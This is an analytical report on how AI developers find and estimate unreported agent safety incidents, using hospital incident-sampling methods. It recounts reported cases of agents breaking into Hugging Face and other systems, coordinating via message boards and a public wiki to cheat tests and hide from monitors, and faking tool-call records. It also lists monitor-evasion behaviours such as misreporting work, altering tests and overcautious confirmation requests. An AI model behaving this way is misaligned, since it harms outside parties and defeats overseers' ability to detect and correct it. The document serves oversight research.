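At OpenAI, several people had seen signs of trouble well before the company understood what was happening. In mid-May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or their tools noticed | What followed |
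|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
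| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the server failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and revoked their credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its internal systems | The next day it linked the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face and began to contain it |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. By then, about eight weeks had passed since the first sighting of the message board and more than three weeks since the first alert.

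In June, the tool correctly raised an alert and the responders identified the test responsible, but they let it continue. They may have done so because scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking skills, much as hospital staff often leave known side effects unreported. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Staff responded to the immediate damage on 5 July, and a later reviewer would have found that day's events by searching for hastily revoked credentials. But on 8 July, agents found another way to use the server as a message board. A monthly review of past runs would have come too late to prevent the break-in, although it could still have counted the earlier events.

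### Cases disclosed in the autumn

In September OpenAI published its first six misalignment reports under its voluntary framework. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, gives what figures there are for how often each behaviour occurred:

| Case | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| A model in training left itself notes telling it not to be subservient to people | 27 times |
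| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training, left itself notes about concealing mistakes | "Many" times |
| A model used exposed credentials without permission, then invented earnings figures | One example |
| A model uploaded a file so that it would have a web page to cite | Several times, first in October 2025 |
| Agents used the internal software server as a message board | No number given |
| Agents told to use only local files shared them through public websites | No number given |

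An OpenAI researcher called the first behaviour relatively infrequent. Without the number of runs OpenAI examined, readers cannot tell whether 27 means a rate of one in a thousand runs or one in a hundred million.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed more cases from a continuing review. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents had collected public information in unexpected ways from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or seen private information. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the incidents on government sites happened without OpenAI's knowledge.

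Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale*, a Romanian account of BBC reporting, says that Reuters reported the wider investigation before OpenAI published the details. The investigation also found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI admitted that transferring the images was not an appropriate use of that data.

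Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, another Romanian account of the BBC's story, reports that OpenAI notified "dozens" of organisations, which is not the same as the number of incidents. OpenAI said some of them might conclude that the information was meant to be public, or that the agent's behaviour was no cause for concern. It also put some of the activity, such as unexpected posts on websites, in a separate category called "agent spam".

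One of the more serious cases involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission in June and got around its access limits. Deschide.md adds that the agents reached files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. It informed the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event.

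Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, based on a Bloomberg story, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police force a false tip about a murder through an online form, and that other agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world effects.

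These cases are consistent with Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, because the company had ruled out only further incidents at least as severe as the first four. But a false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, even though it damages no computer system.

### What outsiders found first

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had traced the activity. For about two months, agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant programming site, to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, while SiliconANGLE reported about 17,000 posts.

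Anyone can edit the wiki, and about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also worked from data on the open web. Huamani and Burke report that it found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Transluce gave OpenAI new details about its agents' activity on government sites, and OpenAI said it was reviewing them. OpenAI's own search had therefore probably missed some activity that was visible from outside the company.

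A developer that relies only on its internal logs can miss events because it searches the wrong transcripts or doesn't search at all, and outsiders cannot check its results. Public edit histories and website owners' logs provide a separate list of events. If OpenAI's internal search missed agents that Nightingale or Transluce had already identified, the company would know the search was incomplete and could look for the reason.

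But outsiders see only part of what agents do. They could find the wiki posts because the pages were public and many of the agents had all but identified themselves. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found to OpenAI. According to The Insider, the model that sent the false tip left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have identified the sender from the form alone. Only the developer's records could connect the tip to a particular run.

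Victims may notice even less. The two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know that anyone had broken in, so a developer that waited for complaints would have missed both incidents.

### Where each case got lost

Events at AI developers can get lost in the same three places as in hospitals. The available evidence on the main cases is as follows:

| Case | Where it got lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
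| Anthropic's four break-ins | Nobody noticed | The incidents came to light only when Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| The message board on OpenAI's server | Noticed but not escalated | A team saw it in May, and leaders were still unaware of it in early July |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Nobody noticed | The Irish Times reports that the company did not know |
| The German wiki | Probably known but not disclosed | Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks |
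| Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear | The access was in June and OpenAI gave notice in September |

The evidence about the wiki is disputed. Nolan reports that the employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them and did not say when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public. No US law required it to disclose the incident.

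What went wrong in the Medicare portal case depends on when somebody at OpenAI first recognised what had happened. If staff first found it during the log review in early September, the main failure was that nobody had noticed for more than two months. If an employee saw it in June, the failure was in not escalating or disclosing it. A developer could settle such questions by recording when each incident happened, when somebody first noticed it, and when the company told the people affected.

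The table does not show that most AI safety events go unnoticed at first. Federal inspectors could compare reasons for missed harm because they started from a sample of patients. The AI cases in the table became public because a developer searched for them, an employee talked to a reporter, or an agent left traces on a public website. The table cannot include events that are still unnoticed.

### What outside investigators were allowed to see

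OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both research non-profits, to examine the Hugging Face incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's 26 August report. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR also classed 7 percent of the transcripts it examined as spoofed, or falsified, which is another reason to check transcripts against independent logs.

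OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. According to Nolan, it covered roughly the week of the break-in, and the investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices (noze gives six). They did not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The May sighting and the June alert were also outside the period. The investigators could study how the agents behaved during the attack, but they were poorly placed to find out why earlier warnings had led to no action.

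Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with developers to keep their access. METR was not paid for the work, which removes one reason to please OpenAI but not the one Krueger raised.

Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. Anthropic says METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. With that access, METR could examine whether anyone at Anthropic saw warning signs before July, which the company's own accounts barely cover.

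METR's other work on Anthropic in the autumn did not answer that question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a risk report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. A larger METR report in November covered the use of AI in Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

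### Why the searches do not give a rate

In July, Anthropic found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about four in every 100,000. After the larger search, the total was seven among 481 million, or about 1.5 in every 100 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, even though Anthropic had found more incidents, because the company added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which probably gave the model no chance to break into anything.

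The larger search included logs from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. One piece of work could therefore produce several transcripts, so the 481 million transcripts can't be treated as a count of runs.

A more basic problem is that both companies were looking for a kind of event they already knew about. Anthropic searched for unauthorised internet access because OpenAI had just disclosed some. Huamani and Burke report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's review was about agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation. A search of this kind can find more cases like the first one, but it would miss a model that invented data without going online, and it reveals little about the agents customers use.

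Anthropic also does not mention any checks that would have allowed an estimate of what the July review missed, such as a random sample of unflagged runs, a second independent reading, or a comparison with staff reports. In the later search, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts from the first stage, leaving about 472 million unexamined in the second. Even a very low rate of missed events among those could add up to a large number.

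OpenAI's published cases are even harder to turn into a rate. The company was still reviewing internet use in late September, so the review's totals were provisional. A month later, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported another disclosure, from two internal coding tasks.

Anthropic did publish rates from simulated tests modelled on the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures help compare models, but they cannot be used as a rate for stored logs, because the test software tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says it does not know how often the same conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise when people use its models.

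## AI monitors compared with staff reports

OpenAI uses an AI monitor to check its internal coding agents, which write and change software for its employees. Employees can also report problems with these agents. OpenAI therefore has two lists of events from the same work, as a hospital does when nurses can file incident reports and reviewers also read the same patients' charts.

### Five months of monitoring

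OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It receives the whole session, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes after a session ends, and it alerts safety and security staff to suspicious cases. People see only the sessions that look problematic, partly to protect privacy.

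The monitor checked tens of millions of sessions in about five months. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked the agents. No real conversation triggered the highest level, meant for behaviour such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 10 million sessions would put the upper limit on the rate at three in 10 million, but only if the monitor detects every case in the sessions it checks.

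OpenAI also grouped the behaviours by how often they occurred. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, gives the groups:

| Frequency | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (less than 1% of traffic) | Getting around restrictions; misreporting what the agent did; hiding doubts from the user |
| Uncommon | Asking for needless confirmation; altering a test so that faulty code passes |
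| Rare but severe | Sending data to unapproved services; deleting data or stopping programs without permission |
| Very rare | Obeying instructions hidden in data; planting instructions for a monitor or grader |
| Never confirmed in real use | Deliberate underperformance; sabotage; scheming |

One percent of 10 million sessions is 100,000, so the common behaviours could have far outnumbered the 1,000 moderate alerts. Reviewers might disagree about whether an agent wrongly telling an employee that it has finished a task is an AI safety event or an ordinary bug, and that choice alone could change the total by a factor of a hundred.

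### Two shares from one table

IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found other incidents as well. Suppose employees reported 20 real events. The monitor found all of these and another 180, which human reviewers confirmed:

| | Staff reported | Staff did not report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found | 20 | 180 | 200 |
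| Monitor missed | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

The table gives two different shares:

- The monitor's sensitivity, measured against staff reports, is 20 ÷ 20, or 100 percent.
- The capture rate, measured against the monitor's confirmed findings, is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 percent.

OpenAI's claim is about the monitor's sensitivity, but the company needs the capture rate to learn how much staff leave unreported. If the monitor had found only five extra events, its sensitivity would still be 100 percent, but the capture rate would be 20 ÷ 25, or 80 percent.

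Neither IT Brief UK nor Shapiro gives the number of employee reports or the number of real events that reviewers confirmed. The 1,000 moderate alerts can't be used as a count of confirmed events, because they include tests and possibly false alarms. Suppose 600 of the alerts were tests, reviewers rejected half of the other 400, and staff reported 20 of the 200 real events that remained. The capture rate would be 10 percent, but dividing the 20 reports by all 1,000 alerts would give 2 percent.

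A perfect match with staff reports is also weak evidence if there were few reports. A monitor that found 20 out of 20 reported events could still be missing up to 14 percent of events like those. If it found 300 out of 300, the limit would be 1 percent.

A fast monitor may reduce the number of staff reports. If the security team contacts an employee an hour after a session, the employee has little reason to file a report, and staff will look less willing to report than they are. A developer could record whether the alert or the report came first. For a random sample of minor alerts, it could also wait a few days before contacting the employee, to see whether they report the incident.

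### Why staff reports are a weak yardstick

Employees can report only what they notice. In one session that IT Brief UK describes, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that followed the rules. An employee who looked only at the result would probably have had nothing to report.

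If staff mostly report obvious events, a monitor can catch every event they report and still miss most events. Suppose there are 1,000 real events, 100 of them obvious. The monitor finds all 100 obvious events and 100 of the 900 subtle ones, while staff report 20 obvious events and no subtle ones. These figures produce exactly the table above. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 200 × 20 ÷ 20, or 200 events, which implies that the monitor missed nothing when it actually missed 800.

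OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. According to Shapiro, it acknowledges that matching employees' reports does not rule out subtler misbehaviour. It also said it could not yet measure with confidence how often the monitor misses events in ordinary work.

One argument for the monitor is that current models usually write out what they intend to do, so a monitor that reads their reasoning should find attempts that employees would never see. This is a good reason to expect the monitor to find more than employees do, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor finds nearly everything, because a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did at Anthropic.

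Tests with known misbehaviour don't need staff reports. In one, OpenAI had an agent try to slip sabotage into code changes. The monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy.

Later experience also suggests that OpenAI's earlier safeguards missed a good deal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that existing tests had not revealed, found during internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring that follows a session as it unfolds. It then tested the new safeguards on a small set of recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, according to the result quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI chose situations in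 which it already knew the model had misbehaved, the test could not measure how often the safeguards miss kinds of failure that nobody has noticed.

### When people and models judge the same transcript

To compare the monitor's classifications with their own, people would have to read a random set of transcripts, flagged and unflagged, without knowing which were which. They should also calculate kappa, because misbehaviour is rare and raw agreement would therefore be misleadingly high, as it was for the ambulance records.

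Agreement will probably depend on the kind of event, so a developer should measure it separately for each kind. Whether an agent used a key that the task did not supply is largely a matter of fact, like a laboratory value in a chart. Deciding whether the agent hid its doubts from the user takes judgement, as did identifying the signs of oversedation on which nurses agreed poorly.

As in hospitals, the human answer is not always right. OpenAI has used models to look for signs in users' reactions that an AI system had failed them, and says that this can reveal misbehaviour the users did not notice. For example, a user might repeat a request three times and then do the work himself without thinking of it as a failure. When the person and the AI monitor disagree, a second person could compare the transcript with the tool calls and network logs.

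### Work that the monitor did not read

A monitor can't detect events in sessions it doesn't cover. In March, OpenAI said that its monitor covered all but less than 0.1 percent of internal coding traffic, with the gaps mostly in custom or local setups. That figure did not include other work that agents did at the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not active in those tests.

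Suppose a developer has 1,000 events, 200 in internal coding and 800 in training and testing. A monitor that covers only internal coding and finds 90 percent of the events there will find 180, or 18 percent of the total. The developer would find far more events by extending the monitor to training and testing than by raising its sensitivity from 90 to 99 percent.

OpenAI has given two slightly different accounts of what it monitored before July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on internal coding rather than research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the focus also included its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. By either account, some training and testing was not monitored.

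*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which outsiders examined what share of its agents' work OpenAI had been monitoring up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives an estimate that roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic was monitored. That would leave at least 6 percent unmonitored, about 60 times the share OpenAI gave in March, although the March figure covered only coding.

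The 6 percent of traffic that is unmonitored could contain much more than 6 percent of the events. If events were ten times as common there as elsewhere, it would contain 39 percent of them. Cybersecurity tests may well be riskier than routine coding, because the agents are supposed to attack something.

With wider coverage, OpenAI might also be unable to claim that the monitor had matched every staff report. In May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent in a training run using the improvised message board. If no monitor flagged that run, a table covering the whole company would include at least one event that staff noticed and the monitor missed.

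### What OpenAI has promised since

OpenAI has extended its monitoring in several steps:

- In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.
- On 1 September, it announced misalignment monitoring for customers' use of Astra-class models, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
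- In October, it said it planned to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work. It would automatically stop any work that fell short, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now monitored its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

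The November statement uses "internal deployment" to mean employees' practical work with a model and treats training and testing as a separate stage, so the statement alone does not show whether it covers tests like those in July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the company's current system in more detail. OpenAI said it monitored every reinforcement learning run and every test for models at least as capable as Astra, but only most of the work of some less capable models.

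The computing power required is one obstacle to reading everything. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The wider system has caught at least one event in training. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model reached the live internet through a network fault. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July break-in with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is an easier test than the September case because OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying the July events.

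More monitoring will also produce more flags even if agents behave no worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks misalignment flags during training to spot new behaviours. To tell whether misbehaviour is rising, OpenAI would have to compare the same kinds of work under the same monitor. For the same reason, a hospital has to start a new data series when it installs a new record system.

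In OpenAI's October system, simple detectors called activation probes check a model's internal activity, and an AI reviewer then examines the sessions they flag. The reviewer also examines a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes did not flag, which could help show what the monitors miss. Each event found in that sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. If the probes led the reviewer to 60 real events and the sample contained four, the unflagged traffic would contain about 80, and the probes would have flagged only about 43 percent of the total.

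This calculation covers only events the AI reviewer can recognise. To find out what the reviewer misses, people would have to read some of the same sessions, including some it had cleared. They could then check which of the confirmed events employees had reported.

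## How a sample of transcripts could estimate unreported AI safety events

US Representative Casar (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter on 2 September how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI can count its disclosures but not all the events, because some have gone unnoticed. It could estimate the total from a random sample of runs, as federal inspectors did with patients, and compare the estimate with its incident register.

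### Fixing the period, the runs and the register

The developer chooses a period, for example January to March 2027, and lists every run in it, including training and testing runs. The list should come from the system that launches runs, because a search of stored transcripts can miss a whole set of them, as Anthropic's search did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

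The developer also has to decide whether to include runs by outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left that incident out of its assessment of the other four and plans to examine it separately.

The choice of period can determine what reviewers find. Casar says that METR and Redwood could investigate 26 June to 13 July. That is longer than the single week other accounts give, but it still leaves out the message boards in May. A developer could avoid suspicion about its choice by reviewing every quarter or letting an outsider pick the quarter.

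Before the review starts, the developer freezes the incident register by giving a dated copy to someone outside the review team. In this example, the date might be 31 May 2027, two months after the period ends, to allow for late reports and complaints. Without a frozen copy, events that reviewers find will also be added to the register, and the capture rate will drift towards 100 percent. OpenAI's list was still growing on 25 September, when Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, reported that the company was still trying to understand everything its agents had done. Anyone comparing a sample with that list would have to remove the incidents that the search had added.

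Each entry in the frozen copy should record its source, such as a staff report, a monitor's alert or an outside complaint. The developer can then calculate one capture rate for staff reports and another for all channels together. The federal hospital studies could not cleanly separate these two rates.

The developer also writes down its definition of an event, its triggers and its sample sizes before anyone reads a transcript. Otherwise the developer could narrow the definition after seeing an embarrassing count.

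### Screening, sampling and reading

Software checks every run for triggers and sorts the runs into a small group with triggers and a very large group without them. The developer reads a random sample from each group, taking a much larger share of the runs with triggers, where events are more common. It then weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

Two reviewers read each selected run independently. They receive triggered and trigger-negative runs in mixed order and do not know which is which. They also do not see the register, because knowing that an engineer reported a run would lead them to expect an event there, which would raise the capture rate. If the two reviewers disagree, a more senior reviewer decides.

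Reviewers need the instructions for each task as well as the transcript and the logs. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The developer should therefore decide in advance how reviewers will judge an action that the instructions neither permit nor forbid.

Some runs are too long for anyone to read in full, so reviewers will probably rely on AI summaries. Casar notes that METR and Redwood could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. People should read the records of a random subset of the long runs without AI help, to see what the summaries leave out.

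The developer can also measure how many events the reviewers miss by including transcripts that it knows contain one. Anthropic has recreated parts of its incidents as simulated tests, and transcripts from similar tests would work. If reviewers recognise 16 of 20 planted events, the developer should raise its estimates by a quarter. Real events may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this correction could be too small.

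### From runs to incidents

After reading the sampled runs, reviewers group connected runs into incidents, and the developer gives less weight to large incidents because they are easier to find. If reviewers read one triggered run in four, an incident with one triggered run has a 25 percent chance of being found, so each one found represents four. For an incident with five triggered runs, the chance that reviewers read at least one of them is 76 percent, so each incident of this size that they find represents about 1.3.

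The correction can change the capture rate a good deal:

| Size of incident | Found in sample | Of these, in register | Estimated total | Estimated total in register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 12 | 2 | 48 | 8 |
| Five runs | 6 | 5 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| All | 18 | 7 | 55.9 | 14.6 |

Weighting lowers the capture rate from 39 percent (7 of 18) to 26 percent (14.6 of 55.9), because staff reported most of the large incidents and few of the small ones.

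Someone who did not review the transcripts then matches the incidents to the frozen register, using run numbers, dates, keys and outside addresses. Some entries will be too vague to match with confidence, for example if an engineer wrote only that an agent had behaved oddly on the network. The developer should calculate the rate both with and without the doubtful matches.

### An example with a million runs

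Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 runs and each event occurs in a single run. The triggers flag 2,000 runs. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 50 events, so the 2,000 flagged runs contain about 200 events. Ten of the 50 events are in the register, a capture rate of 20 percent, so the register contains about 40 of the 200.

Reviewers also read 3,000 of the 998,000 trigger-negative runs and find no events. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 percent of those runs could contain an event, or about 1,000 runs. If staff reported none of these events, the register captured only 40 of 1,200, or about 3 percent. The developer should therefore report the register's capture rate as a range of 3 to 20 percent.

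More reading raises the lower end of the range, provided that reviewers still find nothing. The last column assumes two reviewers at 20 minutes per run:

| Trigger-negative runs read | Events they could still contain | Lowest capture rate | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 2,000 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 50 | 16% | 40,000 |

If reviewers found one event among the first 3,000 runs, it would represent about 333 events in the whole group, with a plausible range of about 8 to 1,850. That one transcript would lower the best estimate of the capture rate from 20 percent to 7.5 percent.

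The range of 3 to 20 percent also doesn't account for chance in the sample of triggered runs. Finding that 10 of 50 events were reported is consistent with a capture rate of 10 to 34 percent in that group. The developer can narrow this interval without reading another sample by counting the entries for triggered runs in its full register. If there are 40 such entries, and reviewers confirm that all of them are real events, the developer only needs to estimate the number of unreported events. Reviewers found 40 unreported events in 500 runs, which suggests 160 among all triggered runs, with an interval of about 120 to 200. The capture rate for triggered events is then between 17 and 25 percent.

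Looking up the entries also tests the assumption that staff reported nothing in the trigger-negative group. If five entries concern runs without a trigger, the triggers missed events that people noticed, and the lower end of the range becomes 45 out of 1,200, or just under 4 percent.

### Why a hospital-sized sample fails

A hospital that reads 240 records a year can expect to find about 100 harm events. Severe AI events are much rarer. In July 2026 Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 240 would have had a 1 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, reviewers would have needed to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total.

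Small samples work better for common, milder events. OpenAI estimated that behaviour such as agents misreporting their actions occurred in less than 1 percent of its internal coding traffic. If it occurred in 0.5 percent of runs, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 cases, enough for a rough estimate. A developer could therefore estimate how often agents mislead their users by sampling, but would have to find break-ins mainly by screening every run.

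The developer could also focus the review on runs in which an agent was able to do damage. Suppose the agent could reach an outside system in only 100,000 of the 998,000 trigger-negative runs. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and find no break-ins, the upper limit on missed break-ins is about 100 instead of 1,000. But this assumes that no break-in was possible in the other 898,000 runs. Anthropic had believed that its test machines had no internet access. The developer would need to check the assumption against network logs and read some of the supposedly sealed runs as well.

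### If software can screen every run

Hospitals sample charts because people cannot read them all, but AI developers can have software read everything. OpenAI is trying to do this, using AI to go through about 50 petabytes of logs month by month, according to *AI agents*, a Greek news report from Newmoney. OpenAI estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text, and it is spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

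A sample cannot replace this search, because OpenAI has to find each organisation that its agents affected, and a sample would miss most of them. But OpenAI cannot tell from the search how much it misses. According to Newmoney, the search looks for cases where models gained or changed access rights, or handled passwords and other credentials, so it could easily overlook other kinds of event.

People could estimate what the search missed by reading a random sample of the runs it cleared. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every run, reading 500 triggered and 15,000 trigger-negative runs would take about 10,300 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost $1.55 million, about as much as three days of OpenAI's log search.

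### Staff and models that adapt to the triggers

People may change their behavior once they know the triggers. An engineer who knows that replacing a key in a hurry prompts a review might wait for the next scheduled replacement, leaving the system exposed for longer. If managers reward a high capture rate, staff may fill the register with trivial reports. The developer can guard against this by counting only events that reviewers would have confirmed under the same definition.

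Models may also adapt to the triggers. According to Casar's letter, investigators found agents faking records of their tool calls and trying to alter transcript logs to avoid detection. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, writes that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when launching it in September. If a developer trains its models to avoid whatever the triggers catch, the models may learn to misbehave in ways the triggers miss.

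Random selection protects against some of this, because a run that avoids every trigger can still be sampled, but the protection is weak when events are rare. Suppose agents in the example learn to avoid the triggers in half of the 200 cases. The estimate from the triggered sample would then fall from 200 events to 100. The other 100 would be among the trigger-negative runs, where a sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. The upper limit of about 1,000 would still allow for them, but a manager who looked only at the best estimate would see a false improvement.

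A developer could keep some triggers secret from most staff and out of training data, and change them occasionally. It could also give the reviewers' findings to the engineers who repair the environments, without using the findings to penalise suspicious reasoning in training.

### Linked runs and harm outside the logs

If the developer selects individual runs at random, the estimate of how many runs contain an event is valid even though events in linked runs are not independent. This is true even if all the affected runs belong to one incident.

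The links matter when the developer wants to estimate a rate for incidents or predict the next quarter. Suppose the 50 runs with an event in the example came from ten incidents of five runs each, and staff had reported two of the incidents. The capture rate would still be 20 percent, but the interval would widen from 10–34 percent to about 3–56 percent because the sample would contain ten incidents instead of 50 separate events. The developer should publish the number of incidents as well as the number of runs, so that readers can see how little evidence there may be.

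Harm that leaves no trace in the logs is a more serious problem, and reviewing more transcripts would not reveal it. Reviewers may see an agent upload a file without learning that a stranger later downloaded it. Seetharaman and colleagues report that OpenAI declined to say when its agents had posted the 53 images from ChatGPT users, or whether the images showed real people.

The developer could take a random subset of the runs in which an agent contacted an outside system and ask the system's owner what happened, as a hospital might telephone patients after they go home. The answers would reveal some of the damage that the transcript does not show, but not all of it, because victims may not have noticed anything, as Anthropic found in July. Any published rate should therefore refer to events visible in the developer's records.

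### Legal protection for what reviewers find

A developer that counts its own failures creates evidence that others can use against it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. He then publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

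Estimating the total number of incidents from the known ones requires knowing what share was captured. If 80 incidents are known, the total is 100 at a capture rate of 80 percent and 1,600 at a rate of 5 percent. A company's lawyers may well prefer that nobody estimate the total.

US hospitals have some protection against this risk. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, courts generally cannot force a hospital to hand over analyses of safety problems that it prepared for a federally listed patient safety organisation. The protection does not cover the patient's chart, so an injured patient can still use the chart in court.

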